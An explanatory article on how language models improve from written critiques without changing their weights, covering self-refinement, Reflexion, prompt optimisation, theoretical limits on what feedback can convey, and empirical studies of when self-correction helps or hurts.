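# Learning from written feedback without changing a model's weights: self-reflection and textual gradients

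## How a model can learn from written feedback without changing its weights

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Developers usually improve a model by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers inside it. A cheaper way is to write down what was wrong with a draft and show the model that comment, which often leads to a better second draft without changing the model. Since about 2023, researchers have built many systems that automate this process, and in many of them the model writes the criticism itself. The field has no settled name. Researchers call it self-correction, verbal reinforcement learning or prompt optimisation, depending on what they are trying to improve, and *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) uses "context training" for the version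 in which one model does the tasks and another rewrites the first model's instructions.

### Weights and context

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They store what the model learned from its training text, from grammar to programming habits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the same set serves every user.

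The context is the text the model has available while it answers. It includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or test results, and the part of the reply already written. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the context to working memory and gives a limit of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each new word of output depends on both the weights and the context. Adding "answer in French" to the context therefore changes the output, and deleting that line brings back the old behaviour because the weights haven't changed.

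This temporary effect resembles learning in a mathematical sense. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that running a standard building block of these models with some text in the context gives the same result as running it without that text but with slightly different weights. These different weights are only a way of describing the calculation. The model doesn't save them, so the next conversation starts with the original weights.

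A written lesson affects a model only when it is in the context, and software can put it there. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes a user who states a preference on Tuesday. Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts it at the start of a new conversation. Notes take up space in the context, though, and accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up.

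### The feedback loop

Nearly all the systems run the same loop. The model makes an attempt, something evaluates it, a written critique describes what went wrong, and the model tries to do better. The loop ends when the attempt passes or the budget runs out.

Evaluation and critique serve different purposes. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) separated them in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, a study of models that repair their own programs. A model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, a model explains the failure, and a model writes the repair. They added the explanation step because error messages usually give little guidance on what to change.

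Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's program sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is right for lists of odd length. When a test runs it on 1, 2, 3, 4, the program returns 3 instead of 2.5, so the evaluation is "fail". A useful critique would be: "A list of even length has no single middle element, so average the two nearest the middle."

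### Four things a critique can change

The obvious use of that sentence is to fix the current answer. The model receives its faulty program along with the critique and adds a case for even lists. The critique has no further use once the answer is right. Self-Refine (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) works this way, with a single model drafting, criticising and rewriting its own answer.

The feedback can also go into the next attempt at the same task. The model then starts again from the original request, with a short reflection added but without the faulty program. For a ten-line function, this differs little from editing the program. The difference matters more for agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. An agent that has bought the wrong product on a shopping site cannot edit the purchase and has to start the task again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues,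 2023) describes a system built for such cases. After a failure, the model writes down which action caused it and what to do instead. The next attempt begins with the last few of these reflections in context, usually one to three.

A critique can also change the prompt for a whole class of tasks. Suppose the median function is one of several hundred programming requests that share the same standing instructions. A line about medians would help with almost none of them, so the lesson has to be more general, perhaps "before answering, work through the program by hand on an empty list, a list of odd length and a list of even length". Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for instructions like this. TextGrad does it by passing written criticism backwards through a system of prompts. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the records of complete runs and proposes new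 wording. The paper treats a system's prompts and its weights as two sets of adjustable parts, and its method adjusts only the prompts.

Finally, an agent can keep the lesson in a written memory that lasts from task to task. After the median failure, it adds a line to a file saying that "statistics functions often need a separate case for even-length lists." Weeks later, it reads the file before writing a function for quartiles. Nobody decides in advance which tasks a note is for, so the agent, or the software around it, has to choose what to store and when to retrieve it. As the file grows, it also has to shorten the notes, which can make them worse.

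### Where the feedback comes from

In the median example, the test supplied information the model did not have, namely that the right answer for this input is 2.5. This is outside feedback, which can also come from an error message, a web search, a person's correction or a reference answer. Self-generated feedback is a critique the model writes of its own work using only the task and the draft. The model might find the problem with even lists by rereading its program, but it missed the problem when writing the program and may well miss it again.

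Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that the source of the feedback explained many of the conflicting results. Correction worked well when models had reliable outside feedback. The survey found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own criticism, though some tasks with unusually favourable properties were exceptions. The models in that survey are now several generations old.

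In many systems, a test detects a failure and the model then writes its own explanation of the cause, which is partly guesswork. Olausson and colleagues measured how much this guesswork hurt repairs by GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. When GPT-4 used its own explanations, 33.3% of the repaired programs passed their tests, compared with 52.6% when it used explanations by human programmers.

Outside feedback also varies in how much information it contains. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) changed only the error messages that agents received when a request to another program failed. On ten deliberately awkward tasks, a diagnosis in plain English raised success rates by 30 to 50 percentage points over a generic error, depending on the model. Machine-readable suggestions for a fix added another 37 to 40 points for two Claude models. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the extra gain was 13 points, too little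 to distinguish from chance with 30 attempts per condition.

In some experiments, the outside feedback comes from an experimenter who checks each draft against the correct answer and lets the model revise only the wrong ones. The model therefore never has the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. A user who does not know the answer cannot do this, and Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic.

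### Scalar reward and reinforcement learning

The main alternative to written feedback is a scalar reward, a single number that rates how good an output is. For example, the faulty median program gets 0 and a correct one gets 1. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Because the change is in the weights, the model doesn't need a reminder in its context.

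Agrawal and colleagues say the procedure usually takes tens of thousands of rollouts, where a rollout is one complete run of the system on a task, including its score. They also say the procedure wastes information. For example, a compiler may print a detailed message about what is wrong with a program, but the scoring reduces the whole message to a zero.

### What a fair test compares

A second attempt can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the critique. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same request produces different programs on different tries. If each independent attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. At least one of the three therefore succeeds 78.4% of the time. For a chance *p* and *k* attempts the formula, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also uses, is

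1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A reflection method that lifts success from 40% to 78% within three attempts may thus have added nothing at all.

The arithmetic assumes that something, such as a set of tests, can recognise the successful attempt. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates coverage, the likelihood that at least one attempt is right, from the ability to pick out that attempt. The formula also gives the wrong result if it is applied to an average success rate across tasks of uneven difficulty. If half the tasks in a set succeed 80% of the time and half never do, the average is again 40%, but three attempts solve only 49.6% of the tasks, because retrying doesn't help with the impossible half. Real sets of tasks are uneven too, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that returns to retrying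 diminish much more slowly across a whole set of problems than the formula for a single problem would suggest. Experimenters therefore have to run the retries to measure how many tasks they solve.

The baseline for that comparison is plain retry, which *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines as follows: after a reset, the same model gets the task and whatever it observes during the new attempt, but no text derived from earlier failures. To keep the comparison fair, all methods share the same first attempt, so none benefits from a luckier start. If that attempt fails, each method continues from the same starting state, with the same number of attempts left and the same limit on steps.

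Comparing feedback-based retries with a single attempt is weak evidence that feedback helps, because retrying alone can raise the score. Adding a comparison with plain retries can reverse the conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave a small coding model with 1.5 billion weights 378 short Python tasks. It solved 56.6% on the first try. With up to eight retries that showed the model its failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. With eight plain retries, which showed it neither, it reached 74.9%. When shown its old program, the model tended to produce nearly the same one again. At 7 billion weights, the two methods were statistically tied, so the result applies to small models and short programs.

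Retrying with a reflection sometimes works better than plain retry. *DecompGym* (2026) tested recent models on designing algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones. Retries succeeded 66% of the time with a reflection and 39% without. The advantage was greatest when the feedback identified the defect. After a checker had rejected the method itself, 42 of 44 retries with a reflection passed that check, compared with 40 of 101 plain retries. When the feedback showed only that the result missed its target, the models had much less information to use in their reflections.

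A fair comparison needs at least equal numbers of attempts, but methods with equal attempts can still use different numbers of tokens, because writing reflections takes tokens too. In Verma's experiment, the smallest model used 5.5 times as many output tokens when it reflected as when it simply retried. Results also depend on how a method divides its attempts. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 did slightly better than plain sampling when it wrote ten different programs and repaired each once, but slightly worse when it wrote two and repaired each ten times.

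Prompts and written memories should also be tested on held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in producing the text. Otherwise an optimiser could copy "average the two middle values" into the standing instructions and pass the median test without making the model any better at programming. Agrawal and colleagues use one set of tasks to generate feedback, another to choose between candidate prompts, and a third to measure the final scores they report.

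### Information and durability

Researchers study how much information written feedback carries and how much of it models use. A pass-or-fail reward answers a single yes-or-no question, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, estimates that common reinforcement learning methods yield roughly one bit of information per episode. A sentence can hold far more. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a comment that a summary is mostly accurate but misses the main character's motivation. Unlike a score, this comment identifies the fault and where to fix it, though the model may still fail to do so.

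The gains may also be short-lived or limited to one task. A critique that helps a model fix a function that computes a median may not help it write the next function. Instructions tuned on one model may not suit its successor, and a file of lessons that helps in the first week may hurt performance by the tenth.

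## How much a written critique can tell a learner

A critique is useful to the extent that it rules out things the learner might otherwise have tried. Xu and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically and showed when learning from critiques is faster than learning from scores, and by how much.

### The learning problem

In the model, a learner makes a series of attempts. On attempt *t* it chooses an action *A*ₜ, which could be a move in a game or a complete answer to a question, and it receives written feedback *O*ₜ. The action also earns a reward *R*ₜ between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it and has to do well using the comments alone. Xu and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is the total reward the learner misses by not choosing the best action every time:

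Regret(*T*) = sum over *T* attempts of (best possible reward − E[*R*ₜ])

E stands for the average over any randomness. A learner is making progress if its regret per attempt falls towards zero.

The learner isn't told what situation it is in, so it considers hypotheses. A hypothesis, written η, is a text that describes the situation fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For a system that recommends films, one hypothesis might be that the user likes fantasy films from this century.

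Feedback helps by ruling out hypotheses. The model represents this with a hypothesis verifier, a function ℓ(*a*, *o*, η) that returns 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback *o* on action *a*, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. A hypothesis can pass this check and still be false. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. The feedback "match" rules out 0, but "miss" rules out nothing, because a miss is possible under all three hypotheses. The feedback "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" gives the learner more information than "miss" alone, because it counts against the fair coin.

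The theory needs three assumptions. One is that the learner can work out the reward *r*(*a*, η) that each action would earn if a given hypothesis were true. Another is that it has a verifier, which in practice means that it can understand the comments. The last is that the feedback is unbiased, so that on average the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other. In symbols, if *O* is the feedback that η produces for action *a*, then

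E[ℓ(*a*, *O*, η)] ≤ E[ℓ(*a*, *O*, η′)] for every action *a* and every other hypothesis η′

This assumption allows individual comments to be wrong, as long as the errors don't consistently favour a false hypothesis. The true hypothesis also has to be among those the learner considers.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues use a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a problem is to learn. It is roughly the largest number of attempts a learner could make, with feedback on each, while still being uncertain before every attempt what its reward would be. It is adapted from the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that see their rewards.

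The exact definition compares two hypotheses. Suppose η′ is true and the learner is considering η. The misfit *D*(*a*) is how much worse η explains the feedback on action *a* than the best-fitting hypothesis does:

*D*(*a*) = E[ℓ(*a*, *O*, η)] − the smallest value of E[ℓ(*a*, *O*, ·)] for any hypothesis

where *O* is the feedback that η′ produces. A new action *a* is "dependent" on earlier actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ if the following holds for every pair of hypotheses, with ε a small tolerance:

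if *D*(*a*₁) + … + *D*(*a*ₙ) ≤ ε², then |*r*(*a*, η) − *r*(*a*, η′)| ≤ ε

A new action depends on the earlier ones if any two hypotheses that the earlier feedback can't tell apart nearly agree on its reward. If some such pair disagrees, the new action is independent of the earlier ones and its reward is still uncertain. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of all those before it, for some tolerance no smaller than ε. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite, because the feedback never helps tell hypotheses apart.

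### Finding a hidden solution

The paper's main example is a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *S* options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With *S* = 10 and *L* = 5, this is like opening a lock with 100,000 possible five-digit codes. The table compares four kinds of feedback. Its second column gives Xu and colleagues' upper bounds on the dimension, and the other figures come from simple counting for the lock.

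| Feedback after each attempt | Bound on the dimension | Attempts needed in the worst case | Average bits learned from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | *S*^*L* | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first mistake | *SL* + 1 | 46 | 0.5 |
| Position and correction of the first mistake | *L* | 6 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | 1 | 2 | 16.6 |

When the feedback is only "wrong", each failure eliminates one code, so an unlucky learner needs all 100,000 attempts. If the feedback gives the position of the first mistake, the learner can work from left to right. It can pick at most nine wrong digits at each of the five positions, so it fails at most 45 times and opens the lock by the 46th attempt. If the feedback also supplies the correct digit, each failure corrects one position, so the learner succeeds by the sixth attempt. A learner that sees the whole code after its first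 failure needs only one more attempt.

These counts include the final success and assume a learner that remembers every comment and never misreads one. The gap widens quickly as solutions get longer. With ten digits, the worst cases are 10 billion, 91, 11 and 2 attempts.

The last column shows where the difference comes from. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one code among 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A learner guessing at random will almost always fail, so the word "wrong" gives it almost no information. A right-or-wrong score provides a full bit only when the learner has an even chance of success, so scores are least informative on the hardest problems.

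Feedback can be very informative without stating the answer. In another of the paper's examples, the target is a string of zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong. If the string has 20 digits and the learner sees only an overall score, it may need more than a million attempts. With the marks, it flips the wrong digits and succeeds on its second attempt.

In all these cases, though, the critic needs some information about the solution. A model without information about the code can write "the third digit is wrong" just as fluently, but that would be a guess.

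### What the theory guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments reveal at least as much as the rewards would. Whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the feedback must help to tell them apart. If η is now the true hypothesis and *D*(*a*) is the misfit of the alternative η′, the condition is

|*r*(*a*, η) − *r*(*a*, η′)|² ≤ *C* × *D*(*a*)

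for some constant *C*. The transfer eluder dimension, with the verifier's penalties scaled by *C*, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for rewards. Comments that say nothing about quality fail this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover every kind of written feedback. The lock shows that comments can also be exponentially better than rewards.

The paper also gives a learning method, HELiX, and bounds its regret. Ignoring slowly growing factors, regret over *T* attempts is at most proportional to *T*^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension. The bound on regret per attempt shrinks as *T* grows, but halving it takes 16 times as many attempts. With stronger assumptions about the verifier, it takes four times as many.

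A large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback names the best action, the learner can succeed at once, yet the dimension may be infinite because the rewards for all the other actions are still unknown. Xu and colleagues leave open how to measure the least feedback a learner needs.

The guarantee weakens when feedback is biased or the learner misreads it. If the true hypothesis can look worse than the best-fitting one by an average of up to Δ, the bound on regret gains a term of order √Δ for each attempt. A similar term appears if the learner misjudges what reward a hypothesis implies. More attempts don't remove either error. In the lock example, a critic that always calls a correct first digit wrong makes the learner discard that digit permanently, and accurate feedback on the other four digits can't then open the lock. Random errors are less harmful because they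 tend to cancel over many comments.

### HELiX in practice

The theoretical version of HELiX keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far, which isn't feasible when hypotheses are text. In the practical version, a language model writes a few hypotheses and proposes the best action for each. A model then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under every hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest score under any single hypothesis, which tests an optimistic guess.

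Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on Battleship and Minesweeper. The model had 20 turns to find hidden ships or uncover safe squares. HELiX earned more reward than a baseline in which the model wrote one hypothesis and acted on it immediately, and more than a version of HELiX that never checked whether the hypotheses agreed. The researchers also went through ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps.

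These experiments modestly support the theory. They show that considering several explanations helps a model explore, but HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The feedback came from the game software, which reported hits, misses and neighbouring mines accurately, so the experiments don't test how well a model copes with a vague or mistaken critique.

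### Capacity and useful information

In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much more information a written critique can hold than a score. A score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. They assumed a critique of 1,024 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token can carry at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits, so the whole critique can carry at most about 17,600 bits, more than 5,000 times as much as the score.

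This is an upper limit on the information the text could encode. A text would reach it only if every token were equally likely whatever came before, and such a text would be gibberish. Real sentences are partly predictable, and much of what they convey may not help the learner improve. Ye and colleagues say that the usable information can be much smaller and that their figure doesn't measure it.

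The lock's code contains 16.6 bits of information, slightly less than the capacity of a single token in this calculation. The learner therefore can't get more than 16.6 bits about the code from a critique, even one of 1,024 tokens.

A comment's content can matter more than its length. *LILO* (2025) describes a system that uses messages in ordinary language to search for the option a decision-maker would like best. Across ten test problems, one message per trial did at least as well as several numerical ratings or comparisons, especially early on. Unlike a rating, which applies to one option, a message can explain which qualities matter most and so help the system judge untried options. The methods that used numbers caught up as trials accumulated.

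### What a reflection can add

When a model writes its own critique, a theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what that critique can contain. The theorem concerns mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which is the average number of bits that knowing *X* reveals about *Y*. For any way *t* of processing *X*,

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, sums this up by saying that processing can't create information out of thin air.

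Now let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* the task, *A* the model's attempt, *R* its score and *Z* a reflection that the model writes from these three. The model's weights are fixed, and any randomness in its choice of words has nothing to do with the answer. It follows that

*I*(*X*, *A*, *R*, *Z*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*, *A*, *R*; *Y*)

A written reflection adds no facts about the answer beyond what is in the task, the attempt and the score. Suppose a model is guessing the five-digit code to a lock, tries 40718 and learns only that it is wrong. The model may write a paragraph about why the third digit seems suspicious, but the other 99,999 codes are still equally likely. The paragraph may do harm if the model treats it as evidence.

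In most tasks, unlike the lock, the answer follows from information the model already has. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a maths problem with a single correct answer already determines that answer, so no uncertainty remains in the technical sense. By this measure even a complete worked solution adds zero bits, though it would help a student who was stuck. The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited ability to work things out, which language models lack.

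A different team, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes these limits into account. It fixes a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use, and asks how much *X* improves the best prediction of *Y* that any of them can make:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ is the smallest average prediction error, in bits, that methods in *V* can achieve without *X* or with it. Processing can increase the amount of usable information. An encrypted message and its decoded version contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but only the decoded one is useful to someone who can't break the code. *Data Checklist* (2024) also notes that processing can make existing information easier to use without adding any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026)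 gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and games against itself.

A reflection can help in the same way. In the earlier programming example, the definition of a median already implies that the answer for 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. Writing out this case while reviewing its program gives the model no outside information, but makes the mistake much easier to see. Self-criticism is therefore most likely to help when checking an answer is easier than producing one. It can't supply a missing fact, such as a user's unstated preference or the behaviour of undocumented software.

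In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested revision without outside information. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered questions, then saw their answers again and were invited to agree or disagree. Revision made little difference on multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. When the models had to guess a film review's star rating, revision made all five worse, raising their squared error by 5% to 29%. Two later models from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

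Tao and colleagues attribute these results to the lack of new information, but the inequality can't be the whole explanation. Human annotators who followed the same procedure raised their average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 83% to 88%. The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers told the models to revise a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models changed fewer answers and the losses shrank but didn't disappear.

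When told only whether each multiple-choice answer was right, a single bit of feedback, all five models scored 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when they revised unaided. Much of the improvement came from leaving correct answers unchanged. GPT-4o, which gained the most, corrected 33.4% of the answers it was told were wrong, about the same as picking at random from the three remaining options.

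## Self-Refine: a model criticises and rewrites its own answer

Self-Refine is one of the simplest systems for using written feedback, because a single model does everything and receives no outside feedback.

### The algorithm

Madaan and colleagues gave the model separate prompts for drafting, criticising and rewriting. The generation prompt contains the task and some worked examples, and the model replies with a first draft. The feedback prompt shows the model the task and its draft, along with examples of useful criticism. These examples name the exact words or lines at fault and suggest a concrete change. The refinement prompt contains the task, every draft so far and the criticism of each one, and the model replies with a new draft. If *M* is the model, *x* the task and + means joining texts together, then

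*y*₀ = *M*(generation prompt + *x*)

*f*ₜ = *M*(feedback prompt + *x* + *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(refinement prompt + *x* + *y*₀ + *f*₀ + … + *y*ₜ + *f*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is draft number *t* and *f*ₜ is the criticism of it. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal that the draft is good enough. The last draft is normally the answer.

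In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to *N*. The first draft adds them one at a time in a loop. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 would be better. The second draft uses the formula, which for *N* = 1,000,000 replaces a million additions with three operations. The model could have used the formula in its first draft without any new facts, but the request doesn't mention speed.

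### Results in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The table shows scores for the first draft and after refinement.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Judges' preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
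| Inventing acronyms | Judges' preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | Concepts included | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs sped up | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

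For the three preference tasks, people compared a sample of outputs without knowing which method had produced them. GPT-4 acted as a second judge, and its choices correlated fairly well with the human ones. GPT-4 also judged the variable names in the readability task. The other three tasks had automatic scores.

The preference scores in the dialogue row are shares of a head-to-head vote, so each pair adds up to 100. GPT-4's result means that judges chose the refined reply about three times as often as the original, not that the refined reply was three times as good. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of about 20 points, combines these vote shares with ordinary success rates.

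Mathematics was the clear exception, with almost no gain. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, yet its feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

The researchers also compared Self-Refine's specific comments with generic ones, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and with rewriting without any feedback. For sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Specificity mattered less in two other tasks. In the same order, ChatGPT scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 for making code faster, and GPT-3.5 scored 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0 for acronyms. In both of these tasks, generic comments produced more than half of the improvement over the first draft that specific comments did.

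Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain why people preferred refined outputs. In a test with ChatGPT, people still preferred the refined output when they compared it with four independent drafts at once. Most of the improvement came early. In the constrained writing task, the average score across the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, then to 46.7 after the second and 49.7 after the third.

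Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from the maths and code-speed tasks in which refinement had failed. The feedback gave the wrong location for the error in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model carried out good feedback badly in only 6%.

### The objection

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that models of the time couldn't reliably find errors in their own reasoning. It attributed several reported successes to how researchers had set up the experiments.

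One problem was that some experiments used an answer key so that models revised only their wrong answers. With the key, even random second guesses would raise the score on a multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction without it. On grade-school maths, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but without it fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

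Another problem was that the first prompt in Self-Refine's constrained writing task didn't make clear that the text had to include every concept, although the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a single draft from a version of ChatGPT included 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Applying Self-Refine to these drafts reduced coverage to 75.1%. One of the method's largest gains therefore seems to have come from stating the task in full.

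They also compared criticism with voting on maths problems, using nine ChatGPT responses for each method. When several copies of ChatGPT criticised one another's solutions, they reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common answer among independent responses gave 88.2%.

In *Self-Contrast*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at why self-correction failed. On grade-school maths problems, reflection fixed 48 of 317 wrong answers but made 52 right ones wrong. When they asked the model for feedback on the same solution several times, it usually either repeatedly called a wrong solution right or gave a different criticism each time.

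Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically. People with no special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, found that step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. But when a model was told where the mistake was, it could often correct the answer.

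Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They accepted that models may be able to judge whether a reply is rude or unsafe, which fits Self-Refine's better results on style and dialogue.

### When checking is easier than answering

The usual reply to the objection is that some answers are much easier to check than to produce. One example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a logic puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a given set holds. Finding such a setting can require a long search, but checking one only means going through the conditions.

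Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five newer models to review and revise their own answers. On SAT puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases for any model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right but 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point.

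The pattern also held within a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Two other models rated how easy each task's answers were to check, and tasks rated easier tended to have larger average gains from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. But revision spoiled few correct SAT answers, which suggests the model did check its work, since a model that ignored its first answer would lose more of the correct ones.

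A strong model can lose accuracy by revising even when it is fairly good at fixing mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − *A*) × *F* − *A* × *B*

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *F* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *B* is the share of right answers that it breaks. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 1,220 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems right. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 errors, or 27%, and broke 31 of its right answers, or 2.5%. The model still ended up four answers worse off, because it had so many more right answers to break. Length limits cut off many of its reasoning traces, so the exact counts may not apply to normal use, but the arithmetic does.

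Zhang tested 29 models that anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some gains were very large. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the maths problems. Such a low first score on grade-school maths suggests that the original prompt left the model performing well below its ability. Huang and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier work.

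### RefineBench

Most of these tests use short answers that are either right or wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests longer and more varied work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities, and come from sources such as the California bar exam and South Korean university essay questions. Each problem has a checklist, averaging 9.9 requirements. Experts reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

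GPT-4.1 grades each answer, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. Even an answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent items would pass only 35% of the time.

The model has five turns, counting its first answer. In self-refinement, it decides for itself what to change and may stop early. In guided refinement, it receives the checklist items that its last answer failed. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models, and the table gives pass rates for five of them.

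| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Across all 34 models, self-refinement changed scores by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. When told what was wrong, most of the large models could fix nearly everything, but small ones still struggled. Much of the difficulty for the stronger models is therefore in identifying what to fix.

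The model learns from the checklist what the graders want as well as what it got wrong, so the contrast measures more than error-finding. The researchers wrote many of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may also reveal part of the solution. Lee and colleagues partly separated these effects by showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without saying which items it had failed. Its pass rate reached 75.8%, which was 44.5 points higher than with unaided refinement. Telling it which items it had failed added another 18.9 points. Part of the first gain might have appeared without any revision if the original question had listed the requirements, as Huang and colleagues' rewritten prompt did.

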